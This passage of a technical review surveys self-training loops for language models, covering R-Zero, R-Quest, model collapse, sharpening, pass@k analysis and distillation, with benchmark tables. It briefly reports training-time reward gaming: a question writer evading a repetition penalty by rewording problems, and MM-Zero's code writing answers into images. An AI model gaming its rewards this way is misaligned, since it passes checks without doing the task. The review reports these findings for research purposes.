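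Li, He and colleagues described the same weakness earlier in 2026 and called it the "diversity illusion". R-Zero penalizes a question only for resembling others in the same batch, so the model that writes the questions can repeat ones from earlier rounds. GPT-4o classified 71% of new questions as repeats of earlier ones at first, and 84% by the end. The model can also avoid the penalty by giving the same problem a different story. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits is solved the same way as one about cars and their wheels, but the two share few words.

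The R-Diverse method keeps a record of past questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. To compare the reasoning that questions require instead of their wording, it uses a separate coding model to turn each question into a short program and another model to measure how similar the programs are. The solver also practises on some old questions each round so that it doesn't forget them. Qwen3-4B-Base improved through all five rounds, reaching an average score of 52.6, but the share of questions that repeated earlier ones fell only from 59% to 53%.

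When Li, Huang and colleagues rebuilt R-Diverse from its published description, its advantage over R-Zero nearly disappeared. Over five rounds, its best score was 49.8 and R-Zero's was 49.1. Differences in code or evaluation may explain the smaller advantage, but the size of R-Diverse's benefit is uncertain.

### Teaching the solver to reject bad questions

Li, Huang and colleagues' method, R-Quest, addresses both faults. Before the loop begins, the solver trains on 1,943 questions from earlier R-Zero runs. GPT-5.6-Sol labeled each question as valid or invalid and supplied reference answers for the valid ones. The solver learns to answer valid questions and to return "INVALID" for the rest. It loses half a point for rejecting a valid question, which discourages it from rejecting every difficult one.

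The solver first checks each new question nine times. If most of the responses are "INVALID", the loop drops the question and gives the writer a negative reward. Otherwise, a frozen copy of the base model compares the question with eight others chosen at random from the batch, and the writer receives no reward if any of the eight poses the same task. If a fraction *f* of the batch poses that task, the question passes with a probability of about (1 − *f*)^8, which is 43% when *f* is 0.1 and 6% when *f* is 0.3. Comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight reduced repetition further but gave lower scores, perhaps because it also suppressed harder versions of familiar tasks.

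The table compares the two methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 46.2 before training.

| Measure | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Average mathematics score after ten rounds | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Valid share of new questions, late rounds | 49.0% (round ten) | 94.5% to 97.5% (rounds four to ten) |
| Majority answers correct on valid questions, round ten | 2.1% | 54.7% |
| Invalid test questions that the solver rejects | 10% to 26% (all rounds) | 86.4% (round ten) |

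By the tenth round, R-Zero's majority answers were wrong or missing on almost every valid question, so even valid questions trained the solver towards errors. R-Quest's were still right about half the time. Its checks for validity and repetition both helped prevent collapse, but the validity check helped more. Without it, scores fell sharply in the later rounds, while removing the repetition check caused a milder decline, with scores staying above the base model's.

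R-Quest calls no stronger model once the loop is running, but it still uses knowledge from outside the model. After the initial training, a tenth of the solver's data in every round still comes from the set that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled, which overlaps with distillation. The initial training raised the average by only 0.9 points, so most of the improvement came during the loop, while the solver was still training on those labelled examples. The ten-round result therefore shows that a loop can last with a small, steady supply of outside labels, but it doesn't show whether a loop could last without them.

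The solver's validity check can also hinder improvement on hard cases. In round ten, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on valid and invalid questions) was 72.9%. It rejected 86.4% of the invalid questions, so it must have accepted only about 59.5% of the valid ones. That figure is based on one response per question, whereas the loop uses a vote of nine. Even so, if the solver is more likely to reject valid questions that it can't solve, the check will remove some of the questions that would be most useful for training it.

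Within five rounds, R-Quest's score on OlympiadBench rose from 39.1% to a best of 46.7%. On the two AIME exams it gained 2.1 and 3.8 points, or about one problem on each.

### Does the filter matter more than the reward?

No program can establish whether a mathematics problem in ordinary English is valid. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding task whose questions can be checked automatically. Qwen3-4B-Base writes a short Python function with an input, then predicts the output. This design follows Absolute Zero, an earlier self-training system for code. A strict filter admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice.

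Pu and colleagues varied the rewards separately from the filter. The solver earned a reward for matching the interpreter's output or for agreeing with its own other answers. The writer earned more when the solver did badly, measured against either the interpreter's output or the output the writer had claimed. The researchers ran the test in Python and repeated it in a tiny invented language where every accepted program outputs exactly one whole number. Accuracy before training was about 14% in Python and 53% in the invented language.

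| Writer's reference | Solver's reference | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Invented language, filter on | Invented language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Interpreter | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| Interpreter | Own agreement | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Own claimed output | Own agreement | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |
| Own claimed output | Interpreter | Not run | 0.6% | Not run | 58% |

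With the filter on, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself did almost as well as one rewarded for correct answers. Without the filter, every Python run collapsed. When the reward was agreement, the solver's answers became nearly unanimous and nearly all wrong within about 200 steps. Unanimity is easiest to reach on ambiguous programs, so the worst questions earned the highest rewards. When the reward came from the interpreter, the runs failed because the writer produced programs whose output changed from one execution to the next or depended on how Python displayed a number. These programs had no single correct answer, so checking against a reference didn't help. In the invented language, where every question has a single answer, solvers with a true reference stayed close to their starting accuracy.

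Collapse came sooner when only the writer used the interpreter than when neither the writer nor the solver did. Pu and colleagues think the writer's cleaner programs made it easier for the solver's answers to converge.

The researchers also let a fixed share of faulty programs through. At 5%, accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%, but the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on the training questions rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 65.1% at 20%, but only 0.4% at 40%, where a broader average that included other coding tests was still slightly above its starting level. A developer who watches only an overall score could therefore miss the collapse of the skill being trained.

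The strict filter prevented collapse, but the solver still stopped improving once it had exhausted the older questions. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the writer's proposals entered the training pool. Allowing some faulty programs into the pool did not help, even after 150 steps of strict filtering.

Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends more on which questions enter training than on how the reward is designed. R-Quest's results suggest the same, since its validity check mattered most in later rounds. But valid questions may not always be enough to keep training stable. SRT, a 2025 method, trains a model on majority-vote answers to existing questions instead of having it write new ones. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports that SRT also improved at first but collapsed in longer runs, and that filtering by agreement only delayed the collapse. Pu and colleagues' runs lasted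 at most 700 steps on two narrow tasks with short, definite answers, so their strict filter may not protect a solver as well in longer runs or on other tasks.

### Is this model collapse?

Huang and colleagues suggest that R-Zero's decline may partly be model collapse, in which models degrade from training on model output. Tail narrowing contributes to this degradation. Most papers on model collapse cite a 2024 study in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues. According to *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026), a collapsing model can forget the distribution of its original data.

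One proposed remedy is to keep real data in every round, which *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* lists as an active area of research. R-Zero uses no real data, while R-Quest repeatedly uses its outside labels. Huang and colleagues tried mixing a human-labelled mathematics set into R-Zero's questions. By the published scores, the mixture averaged 51.0 on the seven tests, against 49.9 for R-Zero's data alone and 50.6 for the human data alone. This small benefit does not show whether real data would prevent the decline in later rounds.

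Experiments on model collapse often have a model write free text with no particular task, and many use very small models. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on OLMo-2, a family of capable open models, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens, starting from nothing or from a few words of its pretraining data, and then continued pretraining on that text. Average scores on six standard tests fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the smaller model, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the larger. Both models also became worse at predicting their original training text.

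A control run on a billion tokens of real text raised the 7B model's average to 60.6 and left the 13B model's at 65.3, so the training settings alone don't explain the fall. Selecting the generated text by predictability produced no gain, and the variety of the text had no consistent relation to the scores. Nakamura and colleagues argue that when self-training does work, it works because of the pipeline that people designed around the model. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it had no questions, votes or checks on correctness. It does suggest that a model gains nothing from simply training on its own text, and that any improvement in a system like R-Zero has to come from how the system selects questions and rewards answers.

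Some reported collapse comes from how the random seed was set. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced a rapid loss of varied wording to vLLM, a popular program for running language models. If a developer fixes the seed for a whole batch, vLLM uses the same random draws for every request and repeats them in each generation. Under these conditions, two small StableLM models began to repeat the same phrases. When Liu and Han changed the seed every generation, or gave each request its own, 98% of the four-word sequences were still unique after three generations. One published experiment with the much larger Gemma-2-27B used the faulty setting. The seed problem does not explain the growing number of invalid questions in R-Zero.

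Theory does not predict collapse in every case either. *Language Generation with Replay* (2026) proves that feeding a generator its own past output is harmless under the strictest definition of successful generation, but that it limits what the generator can achieve under two weaker definitions.

### Loops that lasted longer

Some loops have run for longer without a decline in performance. In *MM-Zero*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images without using any outside images or questions. One copy of the model describes a picture and writes an easy and a hard question about it, a second writes code to draw the picture, and a third, the solver, answers the questions. The code has to run, and the easy question tests whether the picture matches its description. The solver trains on majority-vote answers to the hard question, as in R-Zero.

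Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on ten tests started at 50.7 and rose over five rounds to 53.0, 53.1, 54.1, 54.2 and 54.5. The last two rounds together added only 0.4 points. A 4B version gained nothing after the first round. At the start, the code it wrote produced a usable picture only about 40% of the time, compared with 70% for the larger models, so it had fewer examples to learn from.

MM-Zero also needed a penalty for overusing one type of picture. Without it, the 8B model improved in the first round but fell below its starting score by the third. The pictures had converged on a few types that were easy to draw, such as histograms. Another version gave more reward for easy questions that the solver could answer, and its code increasingly wrote the answers into the pictures.

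A search engine can also bring in new material each round. In *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), a question-writing model searched Wikipedia and based its questions and answers on the passages it found. It received the highest reward when exactly one of the solver's five attempts matched its answer, and no reward for difficulty when all or none did. Qwen2.5-3B's share of exactly correct answers across seven tests rose from 30.4% after the first round to 32.6% after the third. The 7B version reached 37.2% in the second round and fell to 36.0% in the third. Further rounds did little for either model. Yue and colleagues attribute some of the instability to a fault in how the system converted text to tokens between searches, which affected the 7B model more often.

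The 7B model's average combines a gain on easy questions with a loss on hard ones. Between the first and third rounds, its accuracy rose from 46.1% to 47.9% on the three tests whose questions need a single fact, but fell from 29.4% to 27.5% on the four whose questions require combining several facts.

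## Does the model gain new abilities or use its old ones more reliably?

Self-training can raise a test score by teaching the model to solve questions it could never solve before, or by making it more reliable on questions it already solved some of the time. R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH by 11 points, but average accuracy alone can't show which happened. Researchers call the gain in reliability sharpening, which means that training raises the probability of answers the model could already produce, without adding new ones. Sharpening can help a lot on a question the model gets right one time in three, but much less on a hard case.

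### Counting solved questions over many attempts

To tell new abilities from greater reliability, researchers sample many answers to each question. Pass@*k* is the share of questions for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is average accuracy. As *k* grows, pass@*k* depends less on how reliably the model answers and more on which questions it can solve at all.

For a single question with success rate *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Since *p* is unknown, researchers draw *n* ≥ *k* answers and count the correct ones, *c*. The standard estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The fraction is the share of groups of *k* answers that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and *k* is 5, then 56 of the 252 possible groups contain no correct answer, and the estimate is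 0.78. Putting 2/10 into the first formula instead gives 0.67, and this shortcut is too low on average.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each question in a test on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 0.20 and its pass@16 is about 0.97. After training, it always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest. Pass@1 has tripled to 0.60, but pass@16 has fallen to 0.60 because extra attempts no longer help. The trained model scores higher than the original with up to four attempts per question and lower with five or more.

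Training on majority votes could produce this result. On 60% of the questions, the wrong answers might all differ, so the correct answer is the most common at 20%. On the other 40%, one wrong answer might come up 30% of the time. A solver that learns to always give its most common answer will then get the 60% right and the 40% wrong. Anyone who needs a single answer per question is much better off with the trained model. But in another round of training, the solver would generate no correct answers to the remaining 40%, so even a perfect verifier would find none.

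### Sharpening as a theory of self-improvement

A model that trains only on its own output receives no new information, so any improvement needs explaining. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, suggest that a model may contain good answers that it recognises more easily than it produces. Their theory gives each response a self-reward, a score that depends only on the model's confidence in it. They define sharpening as any process that shifts the model towards the responses with the highest self-reward.

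The paper mainly analyses the simplest such score, the log of the probability that the model assigns to the whole response. This is easy to calculate for a given response, but finding the most probable response can be extremely hard. Choosing the most probable word at each step doesn't always find it. Suppose 60% of a model's responses begin with "Let" and then split evenly among ten continuations, while 40% begin with "First" and all continue the same way. Choosing word by word produces a response with a probability of 6% and misses the one with 40%.

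Huang and colleagues count a model as sharpened if, on nearly all prompts, it nearly always gives the response that the original model considered most probable. The number of samples needed to reach that point depends on the coverage coefficient, which is the average over prompts of 1/*m*, where *m* is the original probability of the most probable response. If *m* is 0.1 for half the prompts and 0.001 for the other half, the coefficient is 505, and nearly all of it comes from the prompts with the lower probability. In the worst case, any method that samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on the most probable of many sampled responses comes close to that minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses sometimes needs fewer samples.

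In experiments with seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 sampled responses often gave higher accuracy than choosing the most probable word at each step. Fine-tuning on the picked responses also helped in the smaller set of cases where the researchers tried it.

This theory gives little reason to expect improvement on hard cases, because sharpening targets the response the model already favours, which may be wrong. The exact solution to the paper's reinforcement learning objective raises each response's probability to a power and rescales the results. If three responses have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a power of five changes these to 92%, 7% and 1%. If only the least likely response is correct, the success rate falls from 20% to 1%. A response with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the power. Exploration doesn't solve this, since it only makes the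 favoured response easier to find. In the self-consistent errors that Tan, Sun and colleagues measured, the favoured response is wrong, so sharpening reinforces it.

### When a model judges better than it answers

A loop can also ask the model to judge its own answers, which helps if the model is better at judging than at answering. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the benefit with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers the model approves minus the accuracy of all its answers. If 40% of all its answers are correct and 55% of the approved ones are, the gap is 15 percentage points. A model that learns to imitate its approved answers perfectly improves by exactly the gap. A related measure, the relative gap, divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement on that question.

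The researchers sampled 128 answers per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. With nearly every method of judging, the weakest models had no positive gap on school arithmetic and competition problems, although they answered some questions correctly. With the more reliable methods, the relative gap grew with the amount of computing used in pretraining.

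The gap also varied by task. On factual questions it was below one point for every Qwen2 model, even the largest, which answered 41% correctly. A model that hasn't learned a fact probably can't recognise it either. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only models with about 70 billion parameters benefited from filtering, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. Filtering raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%.

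Song and colleagues then repeated the loop with four Qwen1.5 models on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every model size. Part of the first-round improvement in the two smaller models came from putting answers in the required format. For the 7B model, pass@*k* rose at small *k* and fell at large *k*, as in the worked example.

Filtering works best on questions that the model often gets right. If the model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and approves correct answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*, accuracy after filtering is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3, filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 75%, but only from 5% to 14%. The model may also judge answers less accurately on hard questions, and if it approves wrong answers more often than correct ones, filtering lowers accuracy. Song and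 colleagues suggest that failing to recognise rare correct answers may explain the decline at large *k*.

### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Reinforcement learning with known answers removes this weakness because the verifier rewards a correct answer even if the model had little confidence in it. This kind of training therefore seems more likely than self-judgement to add abilities. The experiments below used known answers and existing questions, mostly written by people, so invalid questions and wrong votes can't explain any limits in their results.

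Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained in this way, mostly at 7 to 32 billion parameters. In mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

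| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the pass@1 improvement on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 fell by less than a point. Another 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Across six training algorithms, pass@256 on the same problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. The evidence that training failed to expand the set of solvable problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always shrinks that set.

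Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 problems, all of which were among the 23 that its base model had solved. On two AIME problems, the base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it could already have generated them.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model solved the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model had answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such GSM8K problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

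The AIME analysis excluded problems that the model occasionally got right without any reasoning, since those might be easy to guess. Among the rarely solved problems that could be judged clearly, the base model had sound solutions for five of six and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but the programming results support the findings, because a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

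The number of attempts matters too, because a long run of failures doesn't prove that *p* is zero. Suppose training raises *p* on one question from 0.05% to 5%. Pass@256 then rises from 12% to almost 100%, so the question looks newly solvable, but the base model could already solve it in about 2,000 attempts on average. With an extremely large number of attempts, even random text would include a correct solution. A pass@*k* curve can show that a model solves more or fewer questions within a given number of attempts, but it can't prove that the base model entirely lacked an ability.

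On long tasks, greater reliability can amount to a new ability in practice. If a solution takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it succeeds about three times in 100,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Making each step more reliable would make the whole task solvable, even though the model could already do every step.

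### Gains that the average can hide

Several later papers argue that reinforcement learning does enable models to solve some problems they couldn't solve before. One work they cite, *ProRL* (2025), ran the training for much longer. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), *ProRL* argues that long training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model failed to solve even with extensive sampling. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes lasting gains of this kind on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, but plateaus on others.

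Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in pass@256 can hide such gains. If one of eight sampled answers is correct, *p* is probably high enough for pass@256 to be close to 1 already. More training on that question can't raise pass@256 much, but Nguyen, La and colleagues found that it can make correct answers to other questions less likely.

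In one test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the MATH training problems 20 times over. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%, so most of the later training went to problems it could already solve almost every time. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, the average share of problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

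Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped being able to solve a larger number of others. Chance can account for part of the gain. Even without training, a question with *p* = 0.2% has a 60% chance of producing 256 failures, and then a 40% chance of at least one success in a fresh set of 256. The researchers analyse this noise separately, and they avoid it in another experiment by comparing scores on whole tests. In that experiment, they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests.

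GRPO learns nothing when all eight answers to a question are wrong, because they all get the same reward. Chen and colleagues gave each of these wrong answers a reward of −1. This makes those answers less likely and others more likely, including some that may be correct. Many of the questions were probably not far beyond the model's ability, since a model with a 5% chance of answering correctly will still often fail all eight times. The method needs a verifier that can reject all eight answers. A majority vote always accepts at least one, so a loop like R-Zero could not use the method without changes.

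The full method concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. On the other three tests, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's, while pass@1 rose by 9 to 13 points. The method therefore did more to prevent the usual drop in pass@256 than to make new problems solvable.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They divided the MATH problems by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each part for 512 steps. They had left out problems that remained unsolved after training, so even the hard set contained only solvable ones. The table shows pass@128 on three tests.

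| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems raised two scores by about a point or less and lowered the third by a similar amount. When training continued to 2,048 steps, overall pass@*k* declined, but it rose steadily on problems that the starting model had never solved. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the overall decline to the model forgetting how to solve easier problems as it learned to solve hard ones. They suggest this explains the conflict with *ProRL*, because a model that starts out doing badly on unfamiliar tasks has little to forget, so the gains outweigh the losses.

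The clearest improvements at large *k* came with outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A version that added about 20 solutions from a teacher in each of three rounds raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. The teacher's solutions gave the models correct reasoning to build on for problems they kept failing to solve.

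*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) generated text from a base model but substituted the trained model's preferred word or word fragment wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The base model could evidently carry out most of the reasoning once the trained model had made a few key decisions. On one AIME problem, for example, the base model on its own failed to check whether two families of solutions overlapped.

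Simply favouring the base model's more probable responses did not consistently reproduce the AIME gain, so sharpening by likelihood does not fully explain the improvement from training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches the more sceptical conclusion that training changes the model's final choice of output but not its internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning.

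### Training on nothing but topic names

These experiments used questions with known answers. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, October 2026) gives the model neither questions nor answers. Its method starts with topic names such as "Abstract Algebra", chosen to cover the subjects of the tests. The model writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. It then solves the question again without seeing its earlier work, and once more after rewording it. The method drops the question if either new answer differs from the original. It also drops questions that the solver already answers the same way every time, because they would teach it little.

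The solver then answers each remaining question, and a second copy of the model, the teacher, scores its response word by word. The teacher is also given the reasoning and answer that the model wrote with the question, and the solver learns to match the teacher's probabilities. At first, this extra information is the teacher's only advantage over the solver. The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the solver's, which stops one bad batch from changing the targets abruptly.

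This design limits the harm from wrong answers. Sick and colleagues turned off both filters and replaced 75% of the answers with wrong ones. The trained model lost 1.9 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, but still beat the untrained model. A model trained with ordinary fine-tuning lost 5.7 points and scored below the untrained model. The teacher can still favour a sensible step when the supplied answer is wrong, whereas fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the error.

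The table shows results for two small Gemma 4 models, the larger of which is E4B. "With reasoning" means the model writes out its thinking before it answers.

| Test | E2B before | E2B after | E4B before | E4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no reasoning | 37.5% | 47.7% | 54.3% | 61.9% |
| MMLU, with reasoning | 69.9% | 71.1% | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (difficult science), with reasoning | 27.8% | 34.3% | 43.9% | 48.0% |
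| GSM8K, with reasoning | 72.7% | 80.9% | 84.4% | 93.0% |

E2B's largest gain was on MMLU without reasoning, where its score rose by 10.2 points. But the untrained model already scored 69.9% when it could reason first, so it had much of the ability it needed, and training let it use some of that ability when answering directly. The gains with reasoning are harder to explain this way, though they could still come from greater reliability. Sick and colleagues report accuracy but not pass@*k*, so their results don't establish whether either model solved questions that it couldn't solve before training, even with repeated attempts.

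The paper states that the method "can only amplify existing knowledge". It also acknowledges that the checks measure consistency rather than correctness, so an error the model repeats can still enter the training data. Hard questions are likely to fail the checks when the model's answers to them vary.

Accuracy on MMLU peaked after seven rounds, then settled about 1.5 points lower, at 46.2% after both 12 and 20 rounds, so the loop stopped improving but did not collapse. Effects on other subjects depended on the mix of topics. Training on the topics of MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, lowered E2B's score on MATH-500 from 56.5% to 51.6%. Training without the HellaSwag topics raised the score to 64.1%.

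### How far the results generalise

Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest model, with 72 billion, dates from 2024. Results may differ with model size. Song and colleagues found that the relative gap between judging and answering grew with pretraining, and that only their largest models could improve at sudoku. Chen and colleagues caution that they tested only models with about 7 billion parameters, on a single training set.

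Frontier models are far more capable. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof also implies two other central conjectures in analysis. The proof doesn't show how much of the models' ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning, self-written questions or long search while working on the problem, so it can't settle the dispute over sharpening. But if a 7B model fails to solve new competition problems after a few hundred training steps, that doesn't establish a limit on AI training as a whole.

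## What changes when a stronger model supplies the questions or the answers?

If a solver never answers a question correctly, a self-training loop has no correct answer to train on. Distillation can supply one because the teacher may solve questions that the student can't. For example, if the student solves a question in 0.1% of attempts and the teacher in 60%, eight attempts yield an average of 0.008 correct answers from the student and 4.8 from the teacher.

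A filter for correct answers still favours easy questions, but "easy" now means questions the teacher usually answers correctly. If the teacher always gets a question wrong, the filter removes it or, if nobody checks, it enters the data with a wrong answer. The coverage argument also still applies when the teacher writes the questions, because *q*(*x*) then reflects the teacher's tendencies, and any topics the teacher leaves out will be missing from the student's training.

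### The same questions with different answers

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, kept the questions fixed and changed the model that answered them. They sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems, then fine-tuned it on up to eight correct ones per problem. Its accuracy on 500 test problems rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they instead fine-tuned the original model on correct answers from a copy trained with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose to 74.2%, close to the copy's 74.8%.

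Both sets of answers had passed the same check, and each model had solved about 97% of the training problems at least once, so the difference came mainly from how the solutions were written, not from which problems they covered or whether the final answers were right. The copy was also no larger than the student, so a teacher can be useful without being larger than its student.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, as the teacher, but left out every problem that the student had failed 256 times. The student's accuracy rose from 60% to 68%, but its lead over the untrained model vanished as the number of attempts grew, which resembles sharpening. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which learned from 800,000 outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, did better, solving 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, against 56.7% for the untrained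 model, a difference of four problems.

Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation raises pass@*k* only when the teacher brings new knowledge. But the unsolved problems they left out were only about 200 of the 7,500, so leaving them out can't explain much of the difference between the two distilled models. The models also differed in their teachers, their questions, and the number of solutions they learned from (fewer than 30,000 for one and 800,000 for the other).

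### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Early distilled models often copied their teacher's style better than its ability. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Most of that output came from conversations people posted online, so ordinary users had chosen the questions.

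About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. A second response from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time.

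However, the models trained on this broad mixture did no better than before, and sometimes did worse, on tests of academic knowledge, facts and programming. The researchers then tried a narrower dataset for Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. They gave ChatGPT ten examples, from which it wrote 6,000 similar questions with short answers.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
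|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. So the same teacher lowered or raised the score depending on the questions. Format probably explains part of the difference, because the test requires an exact match and the conversations teach a model to give long answers. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that conversational training conflicts with the benchmarks.

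More imitation data barely improved the models, while a larger base model helped considerably. Gudibande and colleagues therefore advised developers to improve their base models instead. They also warned that training a model on answers it lacks the knowledge to support may teach it to guess.

### Distilled reasoning models

By 2025, developers were distilling long written reasoning about mathematics, programming and science instead of assorted conversations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes six open models fine-tuned on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1. The table shows three of them and a 32B model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

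| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The distilled 7B model scored within 5 points of its teacher on MATH-500, the easiest of these tests for the teacher, but trailed it by 22 to 28 points on the other three. A 32B model trained by distillation scored more than 25 points higher on AIME than one trained by reinforcement learning, though the teacher had itself already been through compute-intensive reinforcement learning.

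Later datasets improved a 7B model further. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million examples answered by QwQ-32B. Accuracy rose from 8.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025 and from 2.0% to 42.7% on the February 2025 HMMT competition, neither of which they had used while designing the dataset. Because the model averaged only 2% on HMMT before fine-tuning, it can have had a success rate of 10% or more on at most one problem in five, so most of the HMMT gain must have come from problems it had rarely or never solved. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, its score fell from 12.7% to 10.2%.

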